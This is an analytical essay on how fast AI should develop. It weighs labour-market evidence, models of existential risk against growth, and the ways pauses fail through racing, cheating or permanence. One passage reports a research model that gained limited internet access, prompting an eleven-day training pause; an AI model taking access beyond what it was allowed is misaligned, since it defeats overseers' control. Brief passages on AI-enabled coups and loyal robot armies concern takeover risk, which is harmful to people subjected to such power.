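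Employers may therefore be reducing their office staff through turnover, as in the example of the million workers, with few dismissals. A slow decline of this kind protects people who already have jobs better than it protects people looking for their first one, because the people employers never hire are mostly young. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

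The report cautions that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this, because the decline began in April 2023, when AI models could do little office work without close supervision. The estimate also assumes that the old trend would have continued. There are about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, while the trend predicts 33.4 million. If white-collar growth had slowed by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019 for some unrelated reason, that alone would explain the whole gap. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* adds that standard statistics can miss jobs that new technologies create.

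*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, used a different method and found nearly the opposite. It compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the occupations that used AI most, but there was no detectable effect on employment. Losses were largest among the lowest-paid quarter of workers and too small to measure among top earners. The estimated loss is $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The method assumes that pay in the occupations that used AI most would otherwise have moved in line with pay in the others, which is doubtful because unusual pandemic pay rises were fading in those years. Office work has probably changed, but the evidence does not yet show whether AI has reduced employment,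 pay or neither.

Forecasts of how work will change over the coming decade depend heavily on how quickly employers adopt automation. *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million US workers may have to change occupation, or six million if adoption is slow and 16 million if it is fast. Only about one worker in seven could make the change with little or no retraining, partly because roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential.

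That forecast is about the speed of adoption, which need not follow the speed of research. If a law stopped companies from training stronger models, employers could keep installing the existing ones. Some pacing plans could even speed up adoption. The cap on research compute that Larsen and Dean propose would shift most of the freed compute to serving customers, making AI services cheaper and more plentiful. Policies that act directly on jobs are therefore a better starting point for anyone mainly concerned about workers. The economic adviser Gene Sperling, whose essay Irwin and Brown report, wants governments to spend the revenue from AI on creating jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He prefers this to cash payments because a tight job market gives workers a choice of offers.

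### A century of decisions in ten years

Governments face a similar problem with their own work, and the speed of research affects them more directly. MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast a century of progress in under a decade, based on an estimate of research effort. In the formula they use, the speed of progress rises with effort to the power of 0.75, so going ten times as fast takes about 22 times the effort. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the effort needed to about 1,000 times over a decade. They multiply this by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

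They expect AI research effort to grow at least ten-billion-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, even if companies stop adding computing power. That is far above the required 10,000, so the estimate could be badly wrong and still meet the requirement. But the margin would not help if the pace depended on a step that extra thinking cannot shorten, such as a five-year clinical trial. They accept that fields like drug development would speed up less than mathematics or computer science.

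"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates a century of technological progress in a decade by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. In this timeline, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within a day, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

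People cannot think ten times faster just because research moves ten times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to a century in which technology advances at its usual rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed timetables. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator had to give at least 15 days' public notice of the advisory meeting on the first vaccine, and held it almost a month after the trial results came out. A month is quick by the usual standards of medicine, but if a century of progress were compressed into a decade, technology would advance as much in that month as it normally does in ten.

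Many of the decisions that would come due have no close precedent:

- Governments would have to decide whether to replace soldiers and police with machines, and whose orders those machines should obey. A dictator today needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse, but a loyal robot army would remove that check.
- Courts and parliaments would have to decide what rights AI systems have, without knowing whether they are conscious. Giving each running copy a vote would hand most political power to whichever system copied itself fastest.
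- Countries would need rules on who may take energy and materials from space, where a single company could come to control more than the whole Earth now produces.

Some opportunities to make good decisions also disappear early. While nobody knows whether the United States or China will lead, both have reason to agree that the winner will share power, since a guaranteed fifth of an enormous prize is better than a one-in-five chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it no longer has that reason to share.

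A discovery does not force a decision until someone can use it, so decisions will arrive more slowly if new technology takes time to spread through the economy, as the two authors concede it may. Weapons are the worrying exception. In 1945, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after the first test.

### Forethought's case for a slower explosion

An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in AI ability that begins once AI does most of the work of improving AI. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition, argues for slowing the explosion because this would delay many of these decisions at once. People would have more time to think about all of them, and about problems nobody has foreseen, whereas a treaty on robot armies would give them more time for that issue alone.

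The essay expresses moderate hope that leaders would agree to slow down. If the economy doubled every six months, it would be 256 times as large by the end of a four-year presidential term, and current leaders could not count on staying in power. But a country that slows down may fear that its rival will not, and people outside a company cannot easily see improvements in its software.

Forethought suggests limiting how many chips or power stations each country builds in a year, because factories and power stations are relatively easy to count. These limits would slow the later, industrial part of the intelligence explosion. Countries could also require humans to supervise work that robots do, which would also slow job losses. During the software stage, a country with a long lead could keep people involved in each round of AI research. It could also choose not to pool its companies' computers,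 since pooling would roughly triple the compute available for the largest training runs.

One way MacAskill and Moorhouse propose to slow the explosion is to start it earlier. If researchers make some of the possible software improvements now, fewer will be left to arrive all at once later, and progress in the fastest years will be slower. So a person can want a slower explosion and still oppose slowing AI today. The plan assumes that early progress uses up a limited stock of improvements. If early progress also reveals new ones, the explosion will just start sooner, with less preparation.

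MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, makes a narrower proposal that the United States commit in advance to a one-month pause at the most important moment, when AI crosses an agreed threshold. During the month, delegates from every country that verifiably paused would draft treaties on AI development, space, democracy and the rights of digital minds. A month is very short for this. The convention that wrote the US constitution in 1787 took almost four months to design one government for thirteen similar states. The treaty delegates could finish in time only if others had done most of the drafting beforehand, or if AI systems did much of it.

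### The long reflection

In *The Precipice*, Ord is far more patient. He proposes that humanity first reach existential security, meaning that existential risk is low and stays low. Next would come what he calls the long reflection, a period in which people work out what kind of future would be best. Only then would humanity start to build it. He expects the reflection to be a conversation open to everyone, with moral philosophy playing a central part alongside other disciplines. He sets no fixed length for this period, and most people would go on with their lives during it.

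The argument for waiting is that present moral beliefs probably contain serious mistakes. If the British Parliament of 1750 could have set property law for all later centuries, it would have made slavery permanent. Slavery's opponents could eventually win because each generation could change the last one's decisions. Advanced technology could remove that possibility. A government could store copies of perfectly loyal AI officials and reuse them for ever, so no later generation of officials would grow up with doubts.

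Choices about space could become permanent without a war. The Sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so whoever first collected even a small part of it could outgrow every rival. Someone could gain such a lead soon. In a November 2026 podcast, Forethought researchers discussed why SpaceX might give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could use this to lock others out. They also discussed whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. One of the researchers, Avi Parrack, expects the United States to build that capability but hold back from using it.

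Giving AI systems too few rights or too many could be a permanent mistake. If AI systems can suffer and the law treats them as property, their owners will profit from keeping the law that way, as factory farm owners do now with animals. If the law gives equal political rights to systems that feel nothing, and those systems then outnumber people a thousand to one, people will have too few votes to take the rights back.

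Ord's idea requires delaying only a few irreversible steps, such as settling other stars. People could still use AI to cure diseases and end poverty in the meantime. Almost nobody now alive would lose anything from the delay, and even a thousand-year wait would lose us only a tiny share of the reachable galaxies. A long delay to these steps is therefore much easier to justify than a long delay to AI as a whole.

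One serious difficulty with the reflection is that someone has to stop every country and company from launching the first ship while it lasts, and an authority with that much power could itself become the kind of permanent mistake the reflection is meant to prevent. Another is that the reflection might never reach an answer. Philosophers have argued about the good life for well over two thousand years, and some of their disagreements may come from differences in values that argument can't resolve.

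Laws that expire are a more modest protection. Forethought recommends them for AI rights and space, and cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite network, began under interim agreements, and their temporary status helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Its members started negotiating permanent terms after five years and brought them into force four years later. However, an expiry date gives little protection if one party becomes strong enough in the meantime to dictate the new terms.

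### Would people use the time?

Perhaps nobody needs to slow down, because AI can speed up deliberation too. AI systems could check claims, forecast the effects of a policy, or negotiate for two governments and then delete any secrets each had revealed. There is some evidence that they can improve people's reasoning. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% for at least two months.

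That experiment was about beliefs that facts can refute, but legislators don't yet have facts that settle whether an AI system can suffer. Good advice may also come too late, since a group could use AI to seize power before anyone had a superintelligent adviser to consult. Leaders may also ignore good advice, since they already choose many of their human advisers for loyalty. A commenter in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the EA Forum concludes that a pause should come as soon as possible, so that researchers can learn how to make AI good at moral reasoning before people rely on it. MacAskill would hold his convention later, when AI can help with the work. The two positions are compatible if the early work improves the advisers and the later pause gives people time to consult them.

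A second reply is that institutions rarely reform until they have to. Governments founded the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and NATO within a few years of the end of the Second World War. But almost sixty years after the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, it is still unclear who may own what is mined from an asteroid. If leaders feel no urgency, another ten years could pass in the same way. This is a good reason to attach a deadline or a specific task to any delay, as MacAskill's convention does. It is a weaker reason for haste, because the reforms of the 1940s came only after a war that killed tens of millions of people.

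People who benefit from present arrangements may also use the time to defend them. A profession that expects AI to compete with it could spend a five-year delay lobbying for stricter licences, which would protect its members and shut out the displaced workers who need those jobs. The surge in Chinese imports to the United States is a discouraging precedent. It lasted more than a decade, but Autor, Dorn and Hanson found only modest increases in government support for the places it hurt, mostly through Social Security and Medicare. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* recommends targeted help over sweeping intervention, and governments can start providing that help at any speed of transition.

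The strongest objection to a slower transition is that poor people would wait longer for higher incomes. Suppose a family lives on $3 a day per person. If a fast transition raised their income by 10% a year, they would have about $7.80 each a day after ten years, compared with about $4 at 3% a year. For a family that skips meals, the extra income is far more urgent than a better-considered treaty on asteroids.

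How much of that gain a slowdown would postpone depends on what slows down. New drugs or much cheaper energy may need stronger AI than exists now, and a pause on research would delay them. But a village clinic with no doctor could gain a great deal from present models, if it had electricity, an internet connection and someone to pay for the service. Governments could hold back the most advanced systems while speeding the spread of existing ones. That would help the clinic, but it would also give clerks and call-centre workers, many of them also in poor countries, less time to find other work.

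## How a slowdown can raise risk or last too long

Holding back the most advanced AI also keeps everyone longer in a world with nuclear weapons, better tools for engineering diseases, and AI that is strong enough to help attackers but too weak to give defenders much protection. Bostrom lists these state risks among fourteen ways a pause could do harm. As Gan points out, a pause suspends the step risk of training stronger models, but people keep using the existing ones, and every month of use is another chance for something to go wrong.

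### Less time at each level of danger

Slower progress can be the more dangerous choice even when each new technology is riskier than the last. Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin their argument for this with a world in which the yearly risk of existential catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. If A is the level of technology and δ(A) is the yearly risk at that level, the total danger X is

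X = ∫ δ(A) / (speed of progress at A) dA,

and the chance of survival is e^(−X). Dividing by the speed gives the time people spend at each level.

Suppose technology passes through three stages of fifty years each, with yearly extinction risks of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.1%, and then becomes perfectly safe. The yearly risks add up to X = 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.25, so the chance of survival is 78%. If progress were twice as fast, each stage would last half as long and the chance would rise to 88%. At half the speed, it would fall to 61%. If progress stopped in the middle stage, the 0.3% risk would continue every year, and the chance of surviving the next thousand years would be about 5%.

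A speed-up near the end of the first stage would lower the total risk, although it would look reckless to people at the time because it would bring the most dangerous years forward. Returning to older technology would not help much. If a disaster set the world back to the technology of 1924, the yearly risk might fall, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

The weak point in this example is that I assumed a safe final stage, which the first model gives no reason to expect.

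 If advanced technology never became safe, catastrophe would be certain at any speed, and hurrying would neither help nor hurt.

### Safety spending that rises with wealth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model gives a reason to expect safer times. People now choose what share x of their possible consumption to enjoy. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like disease monitoring or by not using risky products. The yearly risk is

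δ = constant × A^α × x^β.

Risk rises with technology because α is positive. But β is larger than α, so a society could reduce the risk by holding its consumption constant and putting all its new wealth into safety.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner weighs a little more consumption today against greater risk to the whole future. In a poor society, extra consumption is worth a great deal, so the planner spends nothing on safety and risk rises with technology. As the society gets richer, extra consumption matters less and there is a better future to lose, so the planner spends more on safety and risk eventually falls. They call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern proposed for pollution. Humanity has a chance of lasting survival in the model only if utility curvature, γ, is above 1.

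In their worked example, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year, and the risk today is 0.1% a year. The risk rises for about another 25 years and then declines, leaving a 65% chance of survival. Jumping ahead ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

The example requires enormous sacrifices. In the long run, consumption grows by only 0.8% a year while technology grows by 2%, so the share of possible consumption that people enjoy falls by about 70% each century.

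### When speed itself is dangerous

Both models so far contain only state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner then consider the risk from developing new technologies. If each experiment carries the same risk however many others are under way, a hundred experiments carry the same total risk whether they take ten years or fifty. But going faster raises the total if laboratories make more mistakes when they rush, or if several new dangers are harder to handle at once.

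Suppose that at today's speed, state risk contributes 0.05 to X and step risk contributes 0.20, and that step risk rises in proportion to speed. Halving the speed doubles the contribution from state risk to 0.10 and halves the contribution from step risk to 0.10, so X falls from 0.25 to 0.20. Halving it again brings X back to 0.25, because the extra years of exposure cancel the benefit of more careful work. If the two starting numbers were reversed, the safest choice would be to double the speed.

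Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in the 2025 version of their paper that the safest speed may be finite for this reason, but that it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk (quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026). They go further in the abstract, writing that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high".

Speed helps in more cases when policy is good, because a planner responds to faster experiments by spending more on safety. Part of this effect depends on the assumption that one safety measure can cover many experiments. Testing sewage for new diseases works this way, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

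### Does society spend enough on safety?

The argument for speed is much weaker if nobody behaves like the planner. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even for people who give future generations no weight. For the United States alone, that would be about $300 billion. Ord estimated that the whole world spent $100 million specifically on existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure is far too low, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work aimed mainly at smaller disasters. But even a hundred times Ord's figure would be only a thirtieth of Jones's minimum for the United States.

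Wealth may not fix this. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. The philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the model, arguing that the worst risks come from technology rather than consumption (Harris 2023, *Summary*). The newer model partly meets this objection because risk in it rises directly with technology, but it still relies on a planner who can reduce that risk by giving up consumption.

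Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves show that faster growth can be disastrous without such a planner. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, whatever happens to technology. Humanity has a chance of surviving if technology grows slowly, but a sufficient acceleration makes catastrophe certain. Slow-moving institutions could put the world in this position. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that faster growth raises the yearly chance of extinction if the world does nothing about existential risk.

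The size of the state risk, the background risk that accumulates during a halt, also matters. If launching superintelligence now carried a 20% risk and the background risk was 0.1% a year, a ten-year halt would break even if it lowered the launch risk by 0.8 percentage points. If half-mature AI raised the background risk to 1% a year, the halt would have to lower the launch risk by more than eight points to break even.

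Supporters of pacing can also reply that they don't want to slow everything. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) recommends delaying dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, so that vaccines and disease monitoring improve during an AI pause. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that this may work better than changing the speed of all research. But advanced AI may be one of the protective technologies.

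### Three kinds of pause

How a pause could fail depends on who imposes it, and Bostrom distinguishes three cases.

A leading company can use some of its lead to take extra precautions. This requires no new authority, and the slowdown ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive, but in early 2026 he thought that it was unclear who was ahead and that any lead was a few months.

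A national government's moratorium can last longer, but it may bring bureaucracy, military exemptions and a greater risk that leaders use the technology to seize power.

An international ban avoids some of the dangers of a national moratorium if it covers military projects and inspectors can verify compliance. But it is the kind of slowdown most likely to become permanent, because nobody anywhere would be free to continue the work.

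### A rival overtakes

If only the leading country stops, its rival passes it and builds the dangerous systems anyway, perhaps with less care. The leader then loses its influence for little gain in safety.

This takes longer than the size of the lead suggests. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. When the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy. The time it needs to catch up is

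T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a),

where G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ here is the share of the gap it closes each month by copying. In the full model, which also includes growing compute, catching up takes 12 months.

If the leader spends those 12 months on safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. Gan's inputs are illustrative, and the result assumes that the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other country's AI.

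Some milder rules do worse than a complete pause. If the follower is ignored, a cap on monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But when the follower is racing, the same cap raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader mostly near the end and lets the follower catch up when models are most dangerous. Rules that reserve fixed minimum shares of compute for customers and safety spread the delay more evenly, and one version lowers the global chance to 41%.

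Companies face similar pressure. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, and the risk rises. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects success to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival anyway, so it may as well try to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). Tan's *The Suicide Region* describes the same trap between countries and finds that smaller disasters do not stop the race.

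The same research supports two replies from advocates of pacing. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to more safety and less speed can get its competitors to slow down too. A country can also lengthen its lead by protecting its research from theft. In Gan's scenario, halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader allows a pause of about 15 months instead of 12 and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 18%.

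### Cheating on an agreement

If both countries stop, neither falls behind, but each could gain by continuing in secret. Gan asks when inspections would make cheating unattractive. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and cheating without being caught in time is worth 3.2. If inspectors have a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating is also worth 2.5 on average, so a country has no reason to cheat. A country that tried anyway would succeed about two times in three.

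The inspectors' job gets harder during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. A secret project that starts later has more compute and catches up sooner:

| Months into the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The agreement is worth only 1.5 more to each country than a race, so after about 19 months neither will pay for enough monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and inspectors can verify it, cooperation lasts about 25 months. The AI Futures Project's proposed pause from 2035 to 2040 would require 60 months of cooperation.

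Closely matched rivals have even less time. A follower that is six months behind, has as much compute as the leader, and relies entirely on its own research needs only 4.4 months to catch up. That is too short for an agreement to begin at the example's normal monitoring cost.

Very dangerous technology also makes an agreement to pause harder to enforce, because enforcement depends on each side's threat to resume development if the other cheats. If resuming means an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused, so the follower doesn't believe the threat. In that version of Gan's model, the threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research.

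Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) concludes that traditional arms control is poorly suited to this technology. Inspections can also expose secrets that a country needs for its defence, a drawback that Gan's figures leave out. Advocates can point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to verified limits on nuclear arms, and that large data centres are hard to hide. They could also add a limit on new chips, which would directly address the reason catching up gets faster.

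### Secret and military projects

If a national moratorium exempted defence work, researchers and money would move to military laboratories, where Bostrom expects more interest in destructive uses, less public oversight, and perhaps less skilled work on alignment. A small group with sole access to the strongest systems would also find it easier to carry out a coup. Without an exemption, developers might move abroad or work in secret, and the least scrupulous would be the most likely to continue.

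Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes. Advocates of a slowdown could reply that the same limits should apply to military projects, which his account of an international ban allows for. Governments would find that much harder to accept than a limit on private companies. Advocates can also argue that secret projects would be smaller and slower than today's open race, so a slowdown could still gain time even if it pushed some work into secrecy.

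### A jump when the pause ends

During a pause in training, factories may keep making chips and researchers may keep finding better algorithms. When the pause ends, companies can use all the new chips and algorithms at once. People then get less time to adjust to each new system than they would have had without the pause.

In Gan's scenario, where compute doubles every six months, development that would have taken 18 months without a pause takes about 11 months after a one-year pause and six and a half months after a two-year pause. By the same formula, it would take less than one month after a five-year pause.

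When a pause ends, companies could keep to the original schedule and put the spare compute into safety, as in Gan's plan for a year of safety research, rather than restart at full speed. But limits on research would then have to continue after the pause, when every company could gain by breaking them. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until ordinary consumer hardware can run a dangerous system, and then no one can enforce any limit.

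### Who controls the enforcers?

To enforce a long pause, a government has to know who owns powerful chips and how they are using them. At first, inspectors might need to visit only a few large data centres. As chips and algorithms improve, smaller computers become dangerous and inspectors need access to more of them. An agency created to watch a few companies could end up watching everyone, and a later government could use it against political opponents. Bostrom fears that a global version could eventually lead to totalitarian rule.

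Advocates of a pause can answer that nuclear inspectors already visit sensitive sites without governing the countries they inspect, and that the winner of an unrestrained AI race might have far more power than any inspector. This is a good defence of a short pause that covers only the largest data centres, but it is less convincing for a pause that lasts until home computers need inspection.

### Campaigns that backfire

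A campaign for a pause can do harm even if it fails. If people call for a pause too early and no disaster follows, the public may ignore them later, when the danger is real. Companies may respond to the pressure by playing down risks and sidelining their safety researchers. Politicians who want to look active may pass rules that add paperwork without making anything safer. Some campaigners could turn to violence. If the campaign succeeded and the pause caused a recession, people could become more hostile to one another.

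Bostrom acknowledges that campaigns for a pause may also bring more money for safety research, as a more acceptable alternative to pausing, and encourage governments to prepare. A government that has never discussed a pause is unlikely to organise a good one at short notice, so staying silent is risky too.

### Halts that outlast their purpose

A temporary halt can become permanent without anyone choosing that, and humanity could then lose most of its possible future. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who means to enter cold water but always prefers to wait another minute. Leaders may likewise postpone a planned launch a little, then postpone it again when the new date arrives. This can happen even if each leader is perfectly consistent, because healthy, middle-aged leaders have good personal reasons to wait, and by the time they are old, other healthy, middle-aged people may have replaced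 them. Competition would normally end such delays, so the danger is greatest when a single authority controls the timing.

Short halts sometimes end on time. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed training without live internet access. The company had a specific fault to fix and could restart on its own authority. Eleven days is too short to reveal much about rivals or political pressure to continue a halt.

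In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, agreed on safety rules, and allowed most of the work to resume.

Nuclear power is a less encouraging case. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose permanently of their most dangerous waste. The ban was still in force in 2025. The biologists who called the halt wanted to return to their experiments, while many supporters of California's law opposed nuclear power altogether. This fits Bostrom's view that a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a broad political movement against the technology.

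Giving up a technology can harm people if they rely on something worse instead. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha found that coal plants and imports supplied most of the missing electricity. In 2019 they estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The benefits, a lower risk of nuclear accidents and less waste, were much smaller even on the highest estimates they considered.

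Supporters of an AI pause can reply that even the worst reactor accident leaves most of the world unharmed, so Germany was avoiding a far smaller danger than an AI pause would. They can also give a pause an end date, so that leaders have to decide again to extend it. Leaders could still extend it repeatedly, but they would have to defend each extension in public, including to people who might die before it ended.

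## How falling returns to consumption change the best pace

Bostrom's timing model needs a figure for how much better each year of life would be after a successful launch. He tries "twice as good" and "ten times as good" without deriving either from evidence. Economists can estimate the part that comes from greater wealth from how people already trade money against the risk of death, such as by taking dangerous jobs for higher pay.

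### What a richer year is worth

In the standard formula, the value of a year of life at consumption c is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or u(c) = ū + ln c when γ is 1.

The constant ū sets how much better life is than death, which counts as zero. When γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value, so value has no upper limit. When γ is above 1, the last term is negative and approaches zero as c grows, so ū is the upper limit.

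Setting ū also requires the value of a year of life today. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life. Spread over the 40 years a typical 40-year-old has left, that is $250,000 a year. Average consumption was around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in it.

If today's consumption is 1 and a year of life is worth 6, a γ of 2 gives a ū of 7, and the formula becomes 7 − 1/c. The table shows what a year is worth at higher levels of consumption:

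| Consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 times today's | 6.69 | 6.59 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| 10 times | 8.30 | 7.37 | 6.90 | 6.495 |
| 100 times | 10.61 | 7.80 | 6.99 | 6.50 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |

With γ at 2, unlimited wealth raises the value of a year only from 6 to 7, and becoming ten times richer brings nine tenths of that gain. Someone offered unlimited wealth at a one-off risk of death should refuse if the risk is above 1 in 7, because a six-in-seven chance of 7 is worth the 6 they already have. But under log utility, a person should accept any risk short of certain death for unlimited wealth.

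These numbers also show whether the family should take the mountain pass, if the city offers only money. Crossing early was better only if a rich year was worth at least 1.8 ordinary ones. At a γ of 2, a rich year is worth at most 1.17 ordinary ones, so the family should wait for the road. Under log utility, they should take the pass only if the city would make them at least about 135 times richer. Bostrom's "twice as good" would require a 400-fold rise in consumption under log utility, and is impossible at any level of consumption if γ is 1.5 or more.

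### The price of a five-year delay

Suppose AI would make everyone ten times richer, everyone has 40 years left to live, and a slower transition postpones the wealth by five years. At a γ of 2, each person loses 0.9 units of utility a year during the delay, or 4.5 in all. A catastrophe at the start would take from each person 40 years worth 6.9 units each, or 276 in all. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least 4.5/276, or 1.6 percentage points. Under log utility, the required reduction is 3.5 points.

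The table repeats this for people who start richer or poorer. In every case AI multiplies their consumption by ten, and the figures are the percentage points of risk that a five-year delay has to remove:

| Starting consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's average | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Today's average | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Ten times the average | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

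When γ is 2, a society that is already ten times richer loses only a tenth as much welfare as before from delaying a further tenfold gain, so it has little reason to hurry. Under log utility, it loses nearly as much as before. Two people who agree about every danger of AI could therefore still disagree about the best pace, and disagree more as the world gets richer.

These thresholds apply when the wait removes almost all the danger. If the launch is still risky afterwards, a smaller improvement justifies the wait, because people get five safe years first. With a remaining risk of 10%, the 1.6-point threshold falls to 0.4 points.

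The figure of 6 is also less certain than it looks. In a 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones uses the same $10 million but puts consumption at $56,000, which makes a year of life worth about 4.5 times consumption. The loss from the delay then rises from 1.6 points to 2.1 at a γ of 2, and from 3.5 to 4.2 under log utility, so the choice of γ matters much more than the choice between 6 and 4.5.

### A one-in-three chance of extinction

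Bostrom describes a model from Jones's 2023 paper, which appeared in final form in 2024. In the model, the danger lasts as long as people run AI. Consumption grows by 10% a year while AI is running and stops growing when people switch it off.

Suppose another year of AI permanently raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. At today's consumption, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. The gain is larger, so people should keep going. But as they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. They should stop when it is worth ten, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

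| γ | Years of AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Under log utility, people should accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity in exchange for a 55-fold rise in living standards. For comparison, US income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. With a γ of 2, people should take only the first few years of growth and then stop.

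If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss is 12% against a gain of 10%, and Jones concludes that people should switch AI off immediately at every γ in the table. That conclusion depends on the uncertain estimate that a year of life is worth 6 times consumption. If it is worth 4.5 times consumption, the loss is only 9%, and under log utility people should run AI for five years at a total risk of nearly 10%. Jones describes the 1% and 2% risks as "completely made up", so the useful result is how much the answer changes when they change slightly.

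The model also assumes that AI is the only source of growth. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, assumes instead that the economy grows by 2% a year without AI. A year of AI then adds 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10, and extinction would also destroy the ordinary growth still to come. With γ just above 1, the best length of time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15 in one case and to zero in another. At higher γ the change is smaller, because the best run was already short.

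Houlden then assumes that a pause can make AI safer. In one test, AI brings 30% growth at a 1% yearly risk, and a six-month pause lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. Houlden's original results favoured pausing mainly when γ was low. This seems backwards, because a low γ gives the strongest reason to hurry towards greater wealth. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code that calculates the best length of pause. In the corrected results, pausing is worthwhile in some cases where it originally was not.

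A rough check suggests that even a very modest safety gain would justify a six-month pause at a γ of 2. By Jones's rule, people should then run this faster AI for about five years, until they are 4.4 times richer. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.95% removes about 0.24 percentage points of total risk over that time. For people with 40 years left to live, getting the wealth six months later is only as bad as adding 0.14 points of risk.

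### How high is γ?

Most estimates of γ from people's behaviour are above 1, and 1.5 is a common middle value. But as *The Economics of p(doom)* acknowledges, the formula uses γ to describe several preferences at once, including how strongly people prefer to spread consumption evenly over their lives and how much risk of extinction they would accept for more consumption. Nobody has shown that people are equally cautious about both.

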